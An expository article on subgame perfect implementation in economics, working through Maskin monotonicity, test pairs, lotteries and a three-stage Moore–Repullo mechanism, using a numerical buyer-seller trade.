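# Subgame perfect implementation and the simultaneous report mechanism

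## The problem, and when one round of moves is enough

Subgame perfect implementation is a method for designing the rules of a game whose players know something that outsiders cannot check. The rules should lead the players, each acting in their own interest, to the outcome they want for the situation they are in. The method belongs to implementation theory, the branch of economics that studies which collective decisions a group can bring about through such rules. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed that a game in stages can secure outcomes that, according to earlier theory, one-round games could not. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, proposed the simultaneous report mechanism, a two-stage design in which people simultaneously report what they know, and one of them makes a further choice only if the reports disagree.

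A small trade shows the difficulty. A seller has one unit of a good, which is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if its quality is low, and which costs the seller nothing to make. If they trade at a price p, the buyer gains the value minus p and the seller gains p. Before either knows the quality, they agree that the buyer should always get the good and pay exactly what it is worth. Then the good arrives and both of them see its quality, but nobody else can. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) takes this example, including the numbers, from earlier work by Oliver Hart and John Moore.

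A buyer can accept a price that leaves no gain from the trade itself if the seller makes a payment to the buyer at signing. That payment settles the overall division, so the price can be used to motivate the seller. Suppose quality depends on how much care the seller takes. At a fixed price the seller earns nothing from taking care, while a price equal to the value gives the seller the whole return. If the parties instead bargained after delivery, the buyer would capture part of that return, and the seller, foreseeing this, would take less care. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017) makes the same argument about a power plant next to a coal mine. Once the plant depends on the mine, the mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal, and a plant owner who expects this may choose a worse location.

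### Why the contract cannot name the quality

If a contract sets a price of 14 for high quality and 10 for low quality, the buyer can receive a high-quality unit, claim it is low quality and pay only 10. The seller can sue, but the court cannot tell who is right. Economists say that quality in this case is observable (the parties see it) but not verifiable (no outsider can establish it).

A second reason contracts leave things out is that people cannot foresee or describe everything that might matter. Aghion and Holden (2011) mention both reasons in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. Hart's coal example is mostly a case of the second, since the plant cannot specify in advance which impurities will matter in ten years' time. Moore and Repullo deliberately rely on the first reason alone. Their solution may require the parties to list all the possible situations, so it would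 not help parties who could not draw up the list.

A court can, however, check what people have said and done. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, point out that the parties can record public announcements and use them in legal proceedings, so a contract can make the price depend on an announcement but not on the quality. Similarly, a club can penalise a member for not voting, though it cannot observe the member's preferences. The question is then whether some set of rules about announcements will lead to the right price.

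The *state* is everything that affects which outcome is wanted, above all the preferences of the people involved (the *agents*). Here there are two states, high and low. An outcome specifies who gets the good and who pays what, including any payment to a third party. It may be a *lottery*, which yields different results with stated probabilities. For example, a half chance of getting the good for free is worth 7 to the buyer in the high state and 5 in the low state. A *choice rule* lists the wanted outcome for each state. Here that is sale at 14 in the high state and sale at 10 in the low state. A *mechanism* is a set of rules for who may say or choose what, when they may do so, and which outcome follows. The same mechanism has to work in both states, because whoever enforces it does not know which one has occurred.

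Moore and Repullo mostly assume *complete information*, meaning that buyer and seller both know the state, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. They also work with *ordinal preferences*, which record how people rank the options but not how much better one option is than another. For example, the buyer would rather buy at 12 than not trade in the high state, and would rather not trade in the low state. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in their survey *Implementation Theory*, explain that no mechanism can go beyond rankings. If the buyer in some third state felt every gain and loss twice as keenly as in the low state, all rankings would be the same and the buyer would behave the same way, so no mechanism could implement a rule that sets different prices in those two states.

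### Asking both parties to name the state

Since both parties know the state, a designer might ask them what it is. Buyer and seller each write "high" or "low" on a slip of paper, without seeing the other's slip. If both write "high", the good sells for 14, and if both write "low", it sells for 10. If the slips differ, there is no sale and each pays 5 to a third party.

| Slips | Outcome | Payoffs in the high state (buyer, seller) | Payoffs in the low state (buyer, seller) |
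|---|---|---|---|
| both "high" | sale at 14 | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| both "low" | sale at 10 | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| different | no sale, each pays 5 | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

The usual prediction for such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Two truthful slips are a Nash equilibrium in either state, because a party who switches loses both 5 and the sale. Two false slips are also an equilibrium, for the same reason. In the high state, if the seller expects the buyer to write "low", the seller's best reply is to write "low" too and take 10. Moore and Repullo use a general version of this scheme to show that making truth-telling *an* equilibrium is a weak requirement. With complete information, a designer can nearly always meet it, provided some outcome is bad enough to punish disagreement.

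Moore and Repullo doubt that the false equilibria can be dismissed just because people naturally expect the truth from each other, mainly because they may all prefer a false equilibrium to the true one. In their example, a manager asks a team of employees about working conditions. If there is an equilibrium in which the employees all shirk, they will probably find it. This concern is weaker in the trade, where a lie that helps the buyer hurts the seller by the same amount. Still, the buyer does better when both slips are marked "low" in both states, the seller does better when both are marked "high" in both states, and nothing in the rules favours the honest pair.

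The standard in the theory is therefore stricter. A mechanism *implements* a choice rule if, in every state, the wanted outcome is the only equilibrium outcome.

### Monotonicity

In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, which circulated from 1977 and was published as Maskin (1999), Eric Maskin identified the property that decides most cases. Suppose the choice rule picks outcome *a* in one state, and the state then changes so that, for every agent, each option that was no better than *a* is still no better than *a*. The rule is *monotonic* if it still picks *a* in every such case.

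Any rule that a mechanism implements in Nash equilibrium must be monotonic. Suppose some equilibrium strategies of the mechanism lead to *a* in the first state. Then no agent can reach an outcome better for them than *a* by changing only their own strategy. By assumption, none of the outcomes an agent can reach this way becomes better for that agent than *a* in the second state. The same strategies are therefore an equilibrium in the second state, and they still lead to *a*. Since the mechanism implements the rule, the rule must pick *a* there.

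The pricing rule in the trade fails this test. An option is a probability q that the buyer gets the good and an amount t that the buyer pays. In the low state, an option is worth 10q − t to the buyer and buying at 10 is worth zero, so the options no better than buying at 10 are those with 10q − t ≤ 0. In the high state, an option is worth 14q − t, which equals (10q − t) + 4q. For those same options this is at most 4, because 10q − t ≤ 0 and q ≤ 1. Buying at 10 is worth exactly 4 in the high state, so none of them has become better than buying at 10. The seller cares only about money and ranks options the same way in both states. Monotonicity therefore requires the price to stay at 10 in the high state, but the parties want it to be 14.

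Any sealed bids or simultaneous reports that form an equilibrium with a price of 10 in the low state are also an equilibrium in the high state, so a buyer in the high state can behave as if the state were low and still pay only 10. The reverse problem does not arise, because buying at 14 falls in the buyer's ranking when the state changes from high to low. The buyer would then rather not trade.

The same algebra works with other numbers whenever the good is certain to change hands and the price rises with the buyer's value. This includes rules that split the gains so that the buyer pays half the value.

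Rules that seem fair can violate monotonicity even in simple problems. Moore and Repullo explain monotonicity's appeal with a bridge. If a town should build a bridge given what its households want, surely it should still build it when every household likes the bridge at least as much as before. But the town also has to decide who pays. Suppose each household is willing to pay 1 for the bridge, and the cost is less than the number of households, so building is worthwhile. If the first household's willingness to pay then rises to 100 and the others' stays the same, many people would think it fair for the first household to contribute more. Monotonicity forbids this because "build, with the old contributions" has not fallen in anybody's ranking, so it must remain the outcome.

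The decision to build is monotonic, but the sharing of the cost is not. The same problem arises in any scheme that charges people according to how much they benefit, not just in public works. Moore and Repullo find it in a risk-sharing contract and in a contract between an employer and a worker. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England staff working paper, gives the everyday example of firms that pay more to workers with better offers elsewhere. Maskin and Sjostrom note that plurality voting also fails monotonicity with three or more candidates, as does the Borda count, which awards points by rank.

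### Where one round is enough

Some useful rules are monotonic. One is majority voting between two options, with an odd number of voters who are never indifferent. Another is the rule that assigns goods as a competitive market would, as long as everyone ends up with some of each good.

Maskin proved that, with three or more agents, a one-round mechanism can implement any monotonic rule that also satisfies *no veto power*. This condition requires the rule to allow an option whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first. It usually holds automatically when people are dividing money or goods, because two people who each want everything have different favourites. Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, showed that a mechanism for three or more agents does not need this condition if it includes lotteries or prizes, which are never used in equilibrium.

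The mechanism Maskin and Sjostrom use to prove the theorem shows the role of monotonicity. Each agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number from one to the number of agents.

1. If everyone names the same state and the same outcome, and the rule picks that outcome in that state, it takes effect.
2. If exactly one agent dissents, the dissenter gets the outcome he or she proposed, but only if it is no better for the dissenter than the others' outcome *in the state the others have named*. Otherwise the others' outcome takes effect.
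3. In all other cases a sum of the numbers determines whose proposal wins.

Nobody gains by dissenting from a true report, since the second provision never gives a dissenter anything better than the agreed outcome, judged by the dissenter's preferences in the reported state. Now suppose everyone names the same false state, and the resulting outcome is wrong for the true one. Because the rule is monotonic, some agent must prefer another option to that outcome in the true state but not in the false one. This agent can dissent, propose that option and get it, so the shared false report is not an equilibrium.

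The numbers in the third provision remove equilibria with wider disagreement. An agent who is not getting a favourite outcome can change number and win, so the disagreement is stable only if nearly everyone already has a favourite outcome, and then no veto power ensures that the outcome is acceptable. This contest over numbers is the least attractive part of the construction. In a common variant, the *integer game*, agents may name any whole number and the highest wins. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues note that economists have widely criticised this game, particularly because a player has no best reply when there is no highest number. The proof in Maskin and Sjostrom avoids unlimited numbers, but it does not consider agents who choose their messages at random.

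The second provision does not help in the trade. Only the buyer's ranking changes between the states, and any option the buyer prefers to a price of 10 in the high state, the buyer also prefers in the low state.

The trade also has only two agents, so when their slips differ, nobody can tell from the slips alone who lied. Maskin and Sjostrom show that the designer then needs to impose an outcome that neither party would lie to get. Blocking the sale and fining both parties meets this requirement, so the small number of agents is not why the pricing rule fails.

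Maskin and Sjostrom find that monotonicity is easy to satisfy when a buyer and seller trade a divisible good, because a buyer with a higher value will always pay more for a little extra. The rule here is not monotonic because the low-state buyer already gets the good with certainty, which leaves no extra to offer. Suppose instead that in the low state the buyer got the good with probability 0.99 and paid 9.90. Buying for certain at 10 would be no better for the low-state buyer, since both are worth zero, but the high-state buyer would prefer it, by 4 to 3.96. The rule would then be monotonic.

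Hitoshi Matsushima and, separately, Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen built this idea into a general theory called virtual implementation, which requires only that the wanted outcome occur with probability close to one. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues repeat two objections to it. The results depend on people valuing lotteries strictly in proportion to the probabilities, and the parties must sometimes accept an outcome they both know is wasteful. When the one chance in a hundred comes up and the sale is off, buyer and seller would both gain by dropping the contract and trading anyway.

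Another approach drops the assumption that people care only about outcomes. Maskin's proof relies on this assumption, because strategies that are best replies in one state remain so in the other only if people don't care what they write. If the buyer dislikes lying even slightly, writing "low" becomes less attractive in the high state, even though the buyer ranks the outcomes as before. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, proved that an arbitrarily small preference for honesty, together with a suitable way to punish one agent separately, allows a simple mechanism to implement any choice rule with two or more agents. The players need very little sophistication. Each discards messages that are worse whatever the others do, then does so once more assuming the others have discarded theirs. But the result depends entirely on a motive that the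 designer cannot observe and that some people may lack.

One round can also be enough under a stronger assumption about how people play. Maskin and Sjostrom describe work by Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava, who assume that nobody uses a message that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Under this assumption, one-round mechanisms can implement almost any rule, monotonic or not. A change of state that leaves an equilibrium intact may still make one of its messages a bad choice in this sense, and the assumption then rules out that equilibrium.

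### What a second move adds

Moore and Repullo also narrow the set of predicted outcomes, but by having the players move in sequence. A simpler game than theirs shows why this helps. The seller either sells at 10 or asks for 13. If the seller asks for 13, the buyer can accept or refuse, and refusing ends the game without a sale.

In the low state the buyer would lose 3 by accepting, so the buyer refuses and the seller does best to sell at 10. In the high state there are two Nash equilibria. In one, the seller asks for 13 and the buyer accepts. In the other, the buyer plans to refuse 13, and the seller believes this and sells at 10. Neither party can gain by changing plans alone, because the buyer never has to carry out the refusal.

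But the buyer's plan is a threat the buyer would not carry out. Faced with a price of 13 for a good worth 14, the buyer gains 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* requires each player's strategy to be a best reply at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches, so it excludes the second equilibrium. The remaining outcome is a price of 10 in the low state and 13 in the high state. This rule violates monotonicity because the sale is certain and the price rises with the value, so no mechanism implements it in Nash equilibrium.

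The gain comes from combining stages with the assumption that the seller will not believe an empty threat. Stages alone are not enough, because Maskin's proof also applies to games with stages if "strategy" means a complete plan for the game. The false equilibrium at a price of 10 is still a Nash equilibrium. Experiments have to test whether real sellers are confident enough to dismiss an empty threat.

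This game is also too crude for most purposes. If the seller may ask for 14 instead of 13, the high-state buyer is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so he loses nothing by carrying out the threat to refuse, and the false equilibrium returns. If the parties want to share the gains, say with prices of 5 and 7, the low-state buyer will accept 7 and the seller will always ask for it. Both problems arise because the choice that reveals the state also involves the price the parties want. Moore and Repullo separate the two. The designer can test the buyer with any pair of options he ranks differently in the two states, and use the agreed prices for the sale itself. They show that with money, or any other good that people can divide and always want more of, almost any choice rule can then be implemented in at most three stages, often even with two agents.

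## Finding a choice that separates two sets of preferences

Suppose a contract designer wants to know whether the buyer values the good at 14 or at 10. The designer can offer the buyer a choice between buying the good for 6 and getting it for free with probability one half. In the high state, buying at 6 is worth 14 − 6 = 8 to the buyer and the half chance is worth 7, so the buyer buys. In the low state, the same options are worth 4 and 5, so the buyer takes the half chance. The buyer's choice reveals the state and does not depend on the contract prices of 14 and 10.

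Two options like these are a *test pair*. To define it exactly, call an agent's possible set of preferences the agent's *type*, and write u(x, θ) for the value of option x to type θ. Options x and y are a test pair for types θ and θ′ if

u(x, θ) > u(y, θ) and u(y, θ′) > u(x, θ′).

Both inequalities have to be strict, because an indifferent agent could pick either option and the choice would reveal nothing.

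Any price between 5 and 7 would work in place of 6. Paying the price raises the buyer's chance of getting the good from one half to one, which is worth 7 in the high state and 5 in the low state. If the free option gives the good with probability q, the price must lie between 10(1 − q) and 14(1 − q). With q = 0, the buyer chooses between buying at, say, 12 and not trading. The buyer then prefers the right option by 2 instead of 1, but never gets the good in the low state. With q = 0.9 and a price of 1.20, the buyer nearly always gets the good, but prefers the right option by only 0.20. A lower q therefore strengthens the incentive but wastes the good more often when the buyer takes the free option.

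The designer does not need exact values. A buyer prefers "buy at 6" whenever the good is worth more than 12, so the same pair also separates a value of 13 from a value of 11. The designer must offer the pair to the buyer, because the seller's ranking is the same in both states and no test pair exists for the seller.

In other trades, the test applies to the seller. Moore and Repullo point out that a state can also describe technology or wealth, because these change how people rank deals even when their basic aims stay the same. A firm that always wants profit will supply a unit for 4 if its unit cost is 3 but refuse if its unit cost is 5. Moore and Repullo also require every option to be feasible in every state, so a mechanism cannot offer "buy at 6" to a buyer who might have only 5 in cash.

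### Test pairs and monotonicity

The pricing rule in the trade is not monotonic, yet a test pair exists. This is possible because monotonicity requires a more demanding test. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) defines a *test allocation* for two states in which the rule picks different outcomes. It is an option that some agent likes no better than the outcome the rule picks in the first state when that state holds, but strictly prefers to it in the second state. A rule is monotonic exactly when every such pair of states, taken in either order, has a test allocation.

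A test allocation has to beat the wanted outcome in one state and not in the other, while the two options in a test pair only have to switch places in the ranking between the states. The buyer prefers both "buy at 6" and the free half chance to buying at 10 in either state, so in a one-round mechanism the buyer would claim one of them even when the report of a low value was true. Charging a fine for the claim would not help, because the proof that the pricing rule is not monotonic covers every combination of probability and payment.

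In a mechanism with stages, the seller can send the buyer to the test pair by challenging the buyer's report. The buyer must then choose one of the two options, whether or not the buyer would have asked for them. The designer can also fine the buyer for reaching this point. A fine of 15 lowers the high-value buyer's payoffs from 8 and 7 to −7 and −8, and the low-value buyer's from 4 and 5 to −11 and −10. Each type still prefers the same option, provided that losing money does not change how much the buyer values the good.

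### How far a bare ranking goes

The test in the trade uses prices and probabilities, but some problems have neither. Suppose a town must put a library at one of three sites, a, b and c, and the designer knows only how residents might rank them.

If two types rank the sites differently and neither ranking has ties, some pair of sites is a test pair. A ranking is determined by which site is better in each pair, so two different rankings must disagree about at least one pair. For example, a resident who ranks the sites a, b, c and one who ranks them b, a, c disagree about a and b, so a choice between those two sites separates them. Three sites allow six rankings without ties, and the designer can separate any two of these rankings with one of three pairwise choices.

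Moore and Repullo's example of a test pair is also of this kind. Two people trade two goods. In one state they are willing to substitute one good for the other, and in the other state they want the goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Suppose a person values a bundle at the product of the two amounts in the first state, and at the smaller amount in the second. Nine units of one good and one of the other are then worth 9 in the first state and 1 in the second, while two units of each are worth 4 and 2. The person's ranking of the two bundles reverses between the states, without lotteries. Moore and Repullo's general condition for implementation in stages, Condition C, relies on reversals like this one.

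If one type prefers a to b and another is indifferent, a and b are not a test pair, because neither type strictly prefers b. The designer can make the indifferent type choose b by adding a small payment to b. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2021) use small payments in this way to turn ties into strict preferences in the longer working-paper version of *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima*. The payment must be small enough that the first type still chooses a, so the designer needs to know something about how strongly that type prefers a.

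Suppose every possible type ranks the sites in the order a, b, c, and the types differ only in how much they like b. No choice between two sites can separate them, because every type would choose the same site.

### Using lotteries to measure intensity

Suppose two types both value a at 1 and c at 0, but the first values b at 0.3 and the second values it at 0.8. The designer can offer a choice between b and a lottery that gives a or c with equal probability. The lottery is worth 0.5 to both types, so the first chooses the lottery and the second chooses b. Any probability of a between 0.3 and 0.8 would also separate them.

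This calculation assumes *expected utility*, meaning that people value a lottery at the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by probability. If b has a value of 0.3, the person is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of a and a 70 per cent chance of c. The end points 0 and 1 are a convention, since a person who felt every gain and loss twice as strongly would make the same choices. A person's choices between lotteries therefore show how b compares with a and c for that person, but not whether one person cares more about libraries than another.

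The test pair in the trade has the same structure. Let a be "get the good for free", b "buy at 6" and c "nothing". Both types of buyer rank these a, b, c. On the scale from 0 to 1, b is worth 8/14, or about 0.57, to the high-value buyer and 4/10 to the low-value buyer. An even chance of a or c is worth 0.5 to both, so the high-value buyer prefers b to it and the low-value buyer prefers it to b. If the designer adds "buy at 12", the rankings themselves differ, because only the high-value buyer prefers it to nothing. A ranking of many priced options therefore contains information about intensity, and how much a designer can do with rankings depends on which options people rank.

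Expected utility also implies that if the designer mixes the same lottery into both options of a test pair, the preference between them gets weaker but does not reverse. Sun (2015), in *Three Essays on Implementation Theory*, uses this in a mechanism with many rounds. When someone disputes a player's report, that player chooses between two lotteries. Each lottery nearly always gives the outcome the earlier reports led to, and otherwise gives its own option from the test pair. If the trade's test pair applies one time in ten, each type of buyer prefers the right option by 0.1 instead of 1.

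### One lottery for each type

A test pair separates two particular types, so the designer has to know which two to separate. If the good could also be worth 12, a buyer with that value would be indifferent between buying it at 6 and having a one-half chance of getting it for free.

Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima proved a lemma in 1992 that avoids this problem. For an agent with finitely many possible types, the designer can find one lottery for each type such that every type strictly prefers its own lottery to all the others. The agent can then report a type and receive the matching lottery. Sun states that the lemma needs two conditions, which are that no type is indifferent between all outcomes and that no two types rank lotteries the same way. Both are necessary, because an agent who is indifferent to everything has no favourite lottery, and two types with the same ranking have the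 same favourite.

The designer can build the lotteries from test pairs, with one test pair for each combination of two types. The designer draws one of these pairs at random and gives the agent whichever option the reported type prefers. An honest agent gets the better option in every pair. An agent who reports another type never does better in any pair, and does strictly worse in the pair that separates the true type from the reported one.

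The trade allows an even simpler method, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1964. The buyer reports a value, and the designer draws a price at random between 0 and 20. If the price is below the reported value, the buyer gets the good at that price; otherwise there is no sale. Reporting too low a value risks missing a good deal, and reporting too high a value risks having to accept a bad one. The results for three possible values are as follows.

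| Reported value | Chance of a sale | Average payment | Worth to a buyer with value 10 | Worth to a buyer with value 12 | Worth to a buyer with value 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.50 | **2.50** | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 2.40 | **3.60** | 4.80 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 4.90 | 2.10 | 3.50 | **4.90** |

Each type does best by reporting its true value, but a buyer with value 14 who reports 10 loses only 0.40, compared with 1 in the test pair. Covering more types at once usually weakens the incentive to tell the truth.

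Prices are essential here. If the only outcomes were "the buyer gets the good" and "the buyer does not", every type of buyer would want the highest chance of getting it. All types would then rank lotteries the same way, and the second condition of the lemma would fail.

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues give a construction that also works for infinitely many types. It gives each type its favourite among all lotteries within a small fixed distance of the one that gives every outcome the same probability. The set is round, so each type has exactly one favourite, and two types share a favourite only if they rank all lotteries the same way.

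For the library, with a distance of 0.25, the type that values b at 0.3 gets probabilities of 53, 29 and 18 per cent for a, b and c. The type that values b at 0.8 gets 47, 40 and 13 per cent. The first type values its own lottery at 0.617 and the other's at 0.590. The second type values its own at 0.790 and the other's at 0.762.

### A lottery that needs only rankings

If the designer knows that residents can rank the sites but doesn't know how strong their preferences are, the designer can ask each resident for a ranking and give probability 1/2 to the site listed first, 1/3 to the second and 1/6 to the third.

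A truthful ranking is then best for the resident under any utility function u that represents their preferences. Suppose a resident prefers x to y but lists y directly above x. Swapping them moves a probability of 1/6 from y to x, which raises expected utility by (u(x) − u(y))/6. Every false ranking contains at least one such pair, and swapping these pairs one at a time leads to the true ranking, with expected utility rising at each step. The method works for any number of options, as long as the probability falls from each place to the next.

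This argument only requires that people prefer probability to move from a worse outcome to a better one, not that they maximise expected utility. The true ranking gives the highest possible chance of the favourite site, 1/2, and of one of the top two, 5/6. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues make the same observation about their version of the result.

They state that version for all rankings except complete indifference, but it fails when some types have ties and others do not, so the ranking lottery needs rankings without ties. Suppose one type ranks a above b above c, and another is indifferent between a and b but prefers both to c. If the second type strictly prefers its own lottery to the first type's, so does anyone of the first type who prefers a to b by a small enough margin, because that person values every lottery almost as the second type does. But that person should prefer the first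 type's lottery.

The designer also cannot guarantee how strong an incentive the lottery provides. A resident who lists b above a loses 0.117 if b is worth 0.3, but only 0.033 if it is worth 0.8 and less than 0.002 if it is worth 0.99. And the lottery doesn't reveal how strongly residents prefer one site to another, since all these residents report a, b, c. If a town wants to build at b only when residents like it nearly as much as a, it still needs a test such as a choice between b and an even chance of a or c.

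The distinction between rankings and utility scales affects how general the results about one-round mechanisms can be. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues assume in the published article that each state fixes one utility scale for each agent, and that the number of states is finite. Matthew Jackson, Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava had criticised an earlier result by Abreu and Matsushima for relying on a finite set of scales. For example, if the designer allows only values of 0.3 and 0.8 for b, a resident who values b at 0.6 cannot report that value truthfully.

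The working paper answers this criticism by requiring a mechanism to work for every utility scale that fits the rankings. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues show that, with money available, such a mechanism exists for a rule that picks a definite outcome in each state if and only if the rule satisfies a slightly weaker version of monotonicity. Under this condition, whenever the rule picks different outcomes in two states, some agent must have another outcome that moves up relative to the first state's pick between the first state and the second, either from no better to strictly better or from strictly worse to at least as good.

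But the agents in this mechanism report scales rather than rankings, both their own and each other's, and the proof treats every possible scale as a separate type. The designer therefore needs to know less than in the published version, but each agent must also know how strongly the others prefer one outcome to another.

### What the designer and the agents must know

None of these methods requires the designer to know how likely each type is. The designer needs a list of possible types and an upper limit on how much any change of outcome could be worth to anyone in money, which determines the size of the fines. In the trade, the outcomes are a sale at 14, 10 or 6 and the free half chance. The largest difference between any two of them is 9 for the buyer and 14 for the seller, so any number above 14 works as the limit.

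An agent who chooses from a test pair or a set of lotteries needs to know only their own preferences. Somebody else has to know those preferences to notice a false report. In the trade, the seller must know the buyer's value, but the buyer needs no private information about the seller, who has only one possible type. Near the end of Sun's mechanism, each player has just one checker, another player who names their type and can send them to a test pair. Sun nevertheless assumes that all players know all types, as do Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, in whose mechanism everyone reports everyone's type.

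| Part of the mechanism | What the designer must know | Whose type the agents must know |
|---|---|---|
| Test pair among the outcomes themselves | Two possible rankings, and a pair of outcomes on which they disagree | The chooser's own ranking |
| Test pair with a price or a lottery | Two possible types, well enough to set a price or probability between them | The chooser's own type |
| One lottery for each type | All possible types, no two with the same ranking of lotteries | The chooser's own type |
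| Ranking lottery | The list of outcomes, and that nobody is indifferent between any two | The chooser's own ranking |
| Fine | An upper limit on what any change of outcome is worth in money to any type | Nobody else's |
| Report about another agent, or a challenge | The possible types of that agent | The type of the agent whom the report or challenge concerns |

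## Building the three-stage Moore–Repullo mechanism

A contract for the trade cannot end with the test pair, the choice between a 50% chance of getting the good for free and buying it at 6, because neither option is the sale at 14 or 10 that the parties want. The three-stage mechanism therefore offers this choice only if the buyer reports a low value and the seller disputes the report, and the designer sets the payments so that this never happens.

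### The rules for the trade

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer gets the good for 14 and the game ends.
2. After "low", the seller accepts or challenges. If the seller accepts, the buyer gets the good for 10 and the game ends.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and then chooses between buying at 6 and the free half chance. If the buyer buys, the seller receives the price of 6 and also 9 from the third party. If the buyer takes the half chance, the seller pays 9 to the third party.

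Sun works out every payoff in this game:

| How the game ends | Payoffs in the high state (buyer, seller) | Payoffs in the low state (buyer, seller) |
|---|---|---|
| "high" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| "low", seller accepts | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "low", seller challenges, buyer buys at 6 | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "low", seller challenges, buyer takes the half chance | −2, −9 | −4, −9 |

We find the subgame perfect equilibrium by working backwards from the last choice. In the high state, a buyer who has to choose from the test pair compares −1 with −2 and buys. The seller foresees this, compares 15 with 10 and challenges an announcement of "low". The buyer foresees the challenge, compares 0 for "high" with −1 for "low", and announces "high", so the good sells for 14.

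In the low state, the buyer would take the half chance, because −4 is better than −5. A challenge would cost the seller 9, while accepting brings 10, so the seller accepts. The buyer gets 0 from "low" and −4 from "high", so the buyer announces "low" and the good sells for 10. Every comparison in both states is strict, so each state has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine in equilibrium.

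A Nash equilibrium with a false report still exists in the high state. The buyer announces "low" and plans to take the half chance if the seller challenges, and the seller expects this and accepts. But carrying out the plan would cost the buyer 1, so it is an empty threat, like the threat to refuse a price of 13 in the two-stage game.

The seller's payoff of −9 assumes that the good is worth nothing to a seller who keeps it. Aghion and colleagues instead add half the good's value to the seller's payoff when the buyer takes the half chance. A false challenge in the low state then leaves the seller with 5 − 9 = −4, which is still below the 10 from accepting.

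### How large the fine must be

Let F be the buyer's fine, and also the amount that the seller wins or loses by challenging. The backward argument needs three inequalities:

- A high-value buyer who lies must do worse than one who tells the truth. This requires 14 − 6 − F < 0, so F must exceed 8.
- Challenging a lie must pay. This requires 6 + F > 10, so F must exceed 4.
- Challenging the truth must cost the seller something. This requires −F < 10, which holds even without a fine.

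The buyer's incentive to lie therefore determines the minimum fine. With a fine of 9, the buyer loses only 1 by lying, whereas the seller gains 5 by challenging a lie and loses 19 by challenging the truth. The designer could drop the seller's penalty, since a false challenge already costs the seller a sale at 10.

The minimum fine of 8 is the difference between the price the parties want in the high state, 14, and the price in the test pair, 6. A buyer who is sure to be challenged pays 6 + F after lying and 14 after telling the truth. If the parties wanted to split the gains with prices of 7 and 5, which the two-stage game could not produce, a fine of just over 1 would be enough. With prices of 5 and 4, the designer needs no fine. A high-value buyer then pays 5 after telling the truth and 6 after lying and being challenged. The seller gets 6 instead of 4 by challenging a lie, but nothing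 by challenging a truthful report.

The minimum fine also depends on the test pair. If the challenged buyer chooses between buying at 12 and not trading, the fine only has to exceed 2. Sun reduces the fines much further with a longer mechanism.

The backward argument sets no upper limit on the fine, because in equilibrium nobody pays it. In practice, the buyer needs enough cash to cover both the fine and the test price, which is 15 here, slightly more than the highest price in the contract. The risk of collusion also limits the fine. After a false challenge, the third party holds both fines, 18 in total. If the seller and the third party secretly agreed to share their receipts, a false challenge would bring them the buyer's fine, F, while accepting would bring them 10. They would lose by colluding at a fine of 9 but gain if it exceeded 10. A designer who worries about this has to keep the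 fine between 8 and 10.

### The general version with money

Moore and Repullo extend the design to any number of types and to agents who all have something to reveal. They assume *transferable utility*, meaning that an agent's payoff is the value of the decision to that agent plus or minus money. Let d be a decision, such as who gets a good or whether to build a bridge, and let v(d, θ) be its value to the first agent when that agent's type is θ. The choice rule names a decision and payments for every combination of types, and the designer may choose any such rule. The mechanism has one phase for each agent, and the first phase goes as follows:

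1. The first agent announces a type θ.
2. The second agent agrees, or challenges by naming a different type θ′.
3. After a challenge, the first agent pays a large amount Δ and chooses between decision x with a payment t(x) and decision y with a payment t(y).

The designer picks the test pair for each combination of θ and θ′ so that

v(x, θ) − t(x) > v(y, θ) − t(y) and v(y, θ′) − t(y) > v(x, θ′) − t(x).

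If the first agent chooses x, which type θ prefers, the second agent receives t(x) but pays Δ. If the first agent chooses y, which type θ′ prefers, the second agent receives t(y) + Δ. Either choice ends the game. If the second agent agrees in step 2, the agents switch roles for the second phase. If neither announcement is challenged, the mechanism implements the outcome that the rule assigns to the two announced types.

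The trade is a special case in which the announced type is "low", the named type is "high", x is the half chance with no payment, y is the sale with a payment of 6, and Δ is 9. One phase is enough because the seller has only one possible type. The trade also leaves out challenges to "high", since no buyer gains by exaggerating the value and paying more.

With more than two types, the challenger must choose which type to name. If the announcement is true, every challenge fails, because the first inequality holds whatever type the challenger names. If it is false, naming the true type always succeeds, and naming another type may too. Suppose the good could also be worth 12, and that a seller who names 12 after an announcement of 10 gives the buyer a choice between buying at 5.50 and the half chance. A buyer with value 12 buys, since 6.50 is better than 6. A buyer with value 14 also buys, since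 8.50 is better than 7, so the seller wins the challenge despite naming the wrong type.

Δ must be large enough that no decision in the rule or the test pairs can make up for losing it. Moore and Repullo therefore assume that the payoffs from these decisions and payments lie within fixed limits for all types. This holds when the number of types is finite. In the trade, any Δ above 14 is certain to work, although the exact calculation shows that any Δ above 8 is enough.

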